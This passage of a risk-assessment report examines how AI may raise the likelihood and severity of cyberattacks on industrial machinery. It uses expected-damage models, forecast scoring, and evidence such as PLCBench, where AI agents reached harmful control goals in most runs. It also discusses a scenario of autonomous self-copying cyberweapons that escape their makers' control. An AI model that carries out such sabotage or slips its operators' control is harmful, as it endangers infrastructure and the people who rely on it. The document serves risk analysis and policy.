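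Even a very unlikely attack can account for most of the expected damage if it is large enough. If the hypothetical country had a 0.1% chance each year of a $10 billion attack, that would add $10 million to expected annual damage, more than twice the $4 million from ordinary attacks without AI. If AI raised the chance to 0.3%, it would add $30 million.

A study of a different kind of attack gives some support for a threefold rise. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) studied malware that copies itself between computers and destroys data. They asked cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write the most powerful exploits within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a $10 billion worm attack in 2026 roughly tripled. But only 17 to 21 people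 answered each round, and worms spread through ordinary computers, so the result is a loose guide to attacks on machinery.

### When the factors move together

Severity can depend on how many attacks succeed at the same time, which simple multiplication ignores. Suppose ten sites each need one repair crew for a week and the country has two crews. If the attacks come at different times of the year, each site is out of action for one week, for a total of ten site-weeks. If they all come on the same night, the crews repair two sites a week and the last two are out of action for five weeks. The total is then 30 site-weeks, so severity triples even though the attackers do the same thing at each site.

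Kane, Webber and colleagues describe the same problem on a national scale in *Defending the Homeland Against Critical Infrastructure Attacks*. In their hypothetical campaign against the United States, the president and several state governors all want the same National Guard units. They also note that many backup generators run for only up to 48 hours. A three-day blackout can therefore do much more than three times the harm of a one-day blackout, and an average hourly cost taken from short outages would understate the harm of the longer one.

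A flaw shared by many sites makes the number of damaged sites vary more without changing the average. If 100 sites each have an independent 1% chance of damage in a year, the average is one damaged site, and the chance of ten or more is below one in a million. If all 100 depend on the same flawed device, and there is a 1% chance that someone exploits it at every site, the average is still one, but there is a 1% chance that all 100 are damaged. The supermarket attacks in France looked more like the second case, so an estimate that treated sites as independent would not have predicted them.

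Success can also change the number of later attempts. Cary and Cebul suggested that attackers who trusted their methods more would attack more often. Murray and colleagues likewise expect a higher success rate to attract more attackers. But publicity about a damaging attack can reduce later attempts if it leads owners to disconnect their exposed equipment.

### Scoring a forecast from 2020

In 2020, Cary and Cebul asked how AI would change the destructive power of attacks on industrial systems. They predicted that machine learning would "make the good attackers better" but would not help less sophisticated ones. They thought it would even increase the technical skill an attack required.

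The prediction about less skilled attackers has proved wrong in the laboratory. In PLCBench, GPT 5.5 worked out how to communicate with unfamiliar controllers and reached the harmful goal in 79% of runs. The agents also managed without the stolen operating data that Cary and Cebul thought attackers would need, because they could watch how the process responded to their actions. US agencies said in August that AI had sharply reduced the expertise needed to write attack scripts.

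There is much less evidence on the prediction about skilled attackers. In the trial of penetration testers, AI raised the average score but not the best one. No public case shows an advanced group failing less often because it used machine learning, and the known failures, such as TRITON, predate such use.

Cary and Cebul mainly discussed software that models a plant's process from its data, and such software probably still favours experts. But they were asking about AI in general, and they did not anticipate a general-purpose AI model that could do much of the hacking itself.

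The score also depends on what counts as help. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Cary and Cebul gave no probability, but if they had been 80% sure that less skilled attackers would not benefit, their forecast would score a poor 0.64 when judged by what such attackers can now do, and a very good 0.04 so far when judged by publicly confirmed physical damage that such attackers have caused using AI.

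A new forecast should include a deadline and a test that outsiders can check. For example, it could ask whether, by the end of 2027, an investigator will publicly confirm that AI chose which component to attack in an incident that broke equipment that year. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten attacks break equipment in 2027, that each has a 10% chance of being one in which AI chose the component, and that investigators have a 20% chance of publicly confirming each such case by the deadline. The expected number of confirmed cases is 0.2, and the chance of at least one is about 18%. The chance that at least one such attack happens, confirmed or not, is about 65%, so an analyst who confuses the two questions could be wrong by a factor of more than three.

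### Is skill the main obstacle?

People who expect AI to cause much more damage usually think attackers mainly lack skill. Others think access, motive or fear of the consequences holds attackers back.

The RAND results are good evidence that hacking skill has become easier to obtain. In RAND's earlier study, people had up to eight hours, and access to the best chatbots of August 2025 gave them no statistically significant gain. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same exercises to AI agents available in April 2026, which solved each one in under an hour. The operators used simple prompts that required no knowledge of hacking and intervened only when a process stalled.

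The title's claim about novices is partly an inference, because the retest measured what the agents could do under simple instructions, not how new volunteers would perform. One model also benefited from progress that a different model had left on the target system, so it may be slower on a fresh target. The results support higher estimates of attempts and access, but not of how often access leads to physical damage, because the exercises involved no machinery.

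Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, worry that states could build fully autonomous cyberweapons. They argue that AI tools can already handle nearly every stage of an attack, so combining them is mostly an engineering problem. Governments have reason to build such weapons because threatening electricity and water gives them leverage, and small powers might want a weapon that retaliates automatically. If the makers lost control, the software could keep copying itself, and it wouldn't be limited by fuel or ammunition as a rogue robot would.

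They acknowledge that no public evidence shows that anyone has deployed such a weapon, and that the final stage, in which the software decides what to do to the target, is the weakest. The software would also choose which component to attack, and when, at that stage. Sabin (2026), in *Future of Cybersecurity*, reports that OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.5 found a similar weakness. The model completed 14 of the 15 tasks in a chain of attack steps but struggled to judge which software flaws were worth pursuing. Newer models may have improved on this.

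Dubber and Lazar make a good case that a weapon that selects its own targets is possible, but they give no probability, so a forecaster can't put their scenario directly into the damage formula. Copying itself would let the weapon make more attempts, but would less reliably raise the share that succeed, since each new plant may have different controls. Dubber and Lazar's concern about losing control has a precedent that did not involve AI. Halstead and Righetti note that the makers of NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, designed it to confine the damage to Ukraine, but it caused severe harm around the world and cost roughly $10 billion.

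Brigadier General Reid Novotny, the chief AI officer of US Cyber Command, told Sabin that the command would never release a tool without a human in the loop. This is one country's stated policy, and the smaller powers that Dubber and Lazar have in mind may not share it.

Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told reporters in April that fear of American retaliation would probably keep hackers from turning off the lights or seriously attacking infrastructure. Within months, suspected Iranian groups had disrupted American water utilities. Fear of retaliation had not prevented attempts by a country already at war with the United States, although it may have limited the harm. The harm could equally have been small because the attackers lacked skill. *A Cyberattack That Will Live in Infamy*, a Washington Free Beacon commentary, describes the intrusion at the British power plant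 that summer as relatively unsophisticated, so the attackers there seem to have caused a shutdown without advanced skill.

Worms provide the best evidence that skill can be the main obstacle. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had used them in WannaCry and NotPetya, two of the most damaging worms ever. The attackers evidently had the motive already and had lacked the exploits. Halstead and Righetti add that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when they were easier to write.

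Probably no single obstacle limits attacks on machinery. A large attack on the grid needs many skills at many sites, and van der Merwe argues that the states best able to organise one have the most to lose from retaliation. At small, exposed sites, such as a village waterworks, attackers already have easy access but lack process knowledge or the wish to cause harm. AI could matter most there, because it can supply general engineering knowledge to people who already want to do damage. For small sites, the forecaster should therefore use a higher conversion multiplier than for large ones, and a separate, lower estimate of severity.

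### What company thresholds and risk models measure

AI companies publish safety policies that set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and they add safeguards when tests show that a model has crossed one. Murray and colleagues call these "if-then" scenarios and object that they measure capability but not risk. The thresholds have no separate figures for access, conversion or severity, so an analyst can infer little about physical damage from the news that a model has crossed a company's cyber threshold. The news is mainly a reason to revise estimates of attempts and access. Halstead and Righetti add that without a published account of how a capability leads to harm, it is hard to know whether a model that does poorly on a test is safe.

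A policy aimed at catastrophes may also set its damage threshold at the wrong level. Van der Merwe concludes that the $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for costly safeguards, because an AI that enabled less skilled attackers to carry it out would probably pose worse dangers elsewhere. He thinks attacks causing $10 billion in damage are easier to achieve and may make a more useful threshold. That threshold would still miss many small attacks, such as those on refrigeration. European rules may be broader. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that the code of practice for the EU's AI Act treats large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks as a systemic risk, which could include using AI to multiply smaller attacks.

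Murray and colleagues' own models come closer to matching the damage formula. Their two infrastructure scenarios involve electricity companies, one with about 500,000 customers and the other with seven to nine million. The models convert all harm into dollars and estimate severity separately. But they multiply the chances of success at every step, from entering the network to the final effect, into a single probability, so the results do not separate access from conversion. The attackers in both scenarios also hold back to avoid full retaliation, which limits severity.

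The models' estimates of AI's effect rest on two sets of software hacking tests, neither of which includes an industrial process, so AI's skill at finding flaws in computer programs stands in for its skill at sabotaging a plant. The models show no consistent pattern in whether AI helps skilled or unskilled attackers more, which is weak evidence against Cary and Cebul's forecast. They also leave out improvements in defence. An analyst could reuse the method but should replace its single chance of success with separate estimates of access and conversion, and base the conversion estimate on tests on real controllers.

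Halstead and Righetti multiply estimates of the attackers' capability, their willingness and the damage. Their study concerns data rather than machinery, but it is useful because it tests whether breaking a forecast into parts helps. In an online discussion of *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a commenter suggested that asking experts directly for the yearly damage might work better than combining many small estimates. Halstead and Righetti did both, and the results had the same order of magnitude. The same people made both sets of estimates after reading the same background report, so the agreement shows consistency more than accuracy.

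The survey also shows how quickly such estimates become outdated. Experts expected AI to reach the assumed level of skill in 2031, and the forecasters expected it in 2029. Both groups answered before Claude Mythos appeared, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative. An analyst should date every multiplier and review it whenever a much stronger model comes out.

### Signs that should change the estimate

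Some events would justify changing a particular factor.

| Observable sign | Factor to change |
|---|---|
| Investigators publish records showing that software chose the component in an attack that broke equipment | Conversion, up |
| An agent does more harm than an expert on a test rig with a separate safety system and operators | Conversion, up |
| A campaign hits important sites that were well protected, and skips exposed ones | Access and severity, up |
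| Attackers regularly act within days of entering a network, where they once took months | Attempts, up |
| A freely downloadable model matches the best restricted models at breaking into networks | Attempts and access, up |
| Agents repeatedly fail against networks with active defenders | Access, down |
| Attacks on utilities draw no response from the victim's government | Attempts, up |
| Waiting times for replacement equipment lengthen | Severity, up |

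Evidence should change the forecast more the more surprising it would have been otherwise. A new model scoring higher on a hacking test is unsurprising, so it should change the estimate little. A published record of software picking out the one vulnerable pump in a large plant would be surprising, and it would be direct evidence on target selection, which no test or incident has yet provided.

Intrusions that cause no damage are also evidence, provided someone counts them. Suppose investigators identify 30 intrusions in which agents reached industrial controls, and none caused lasting damage. The chance of this would be about 2% if the conversion rate were 12%, as in the central case, and about 21% if it were 5%. An analyst who had thought the two rates equally likely should now favour 5% by about ten to one. The count should include only intrusions in which the attacker tried to do harm,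 which would exclude the Siemens campaign because the agencies judged that its attackers were still exploring.
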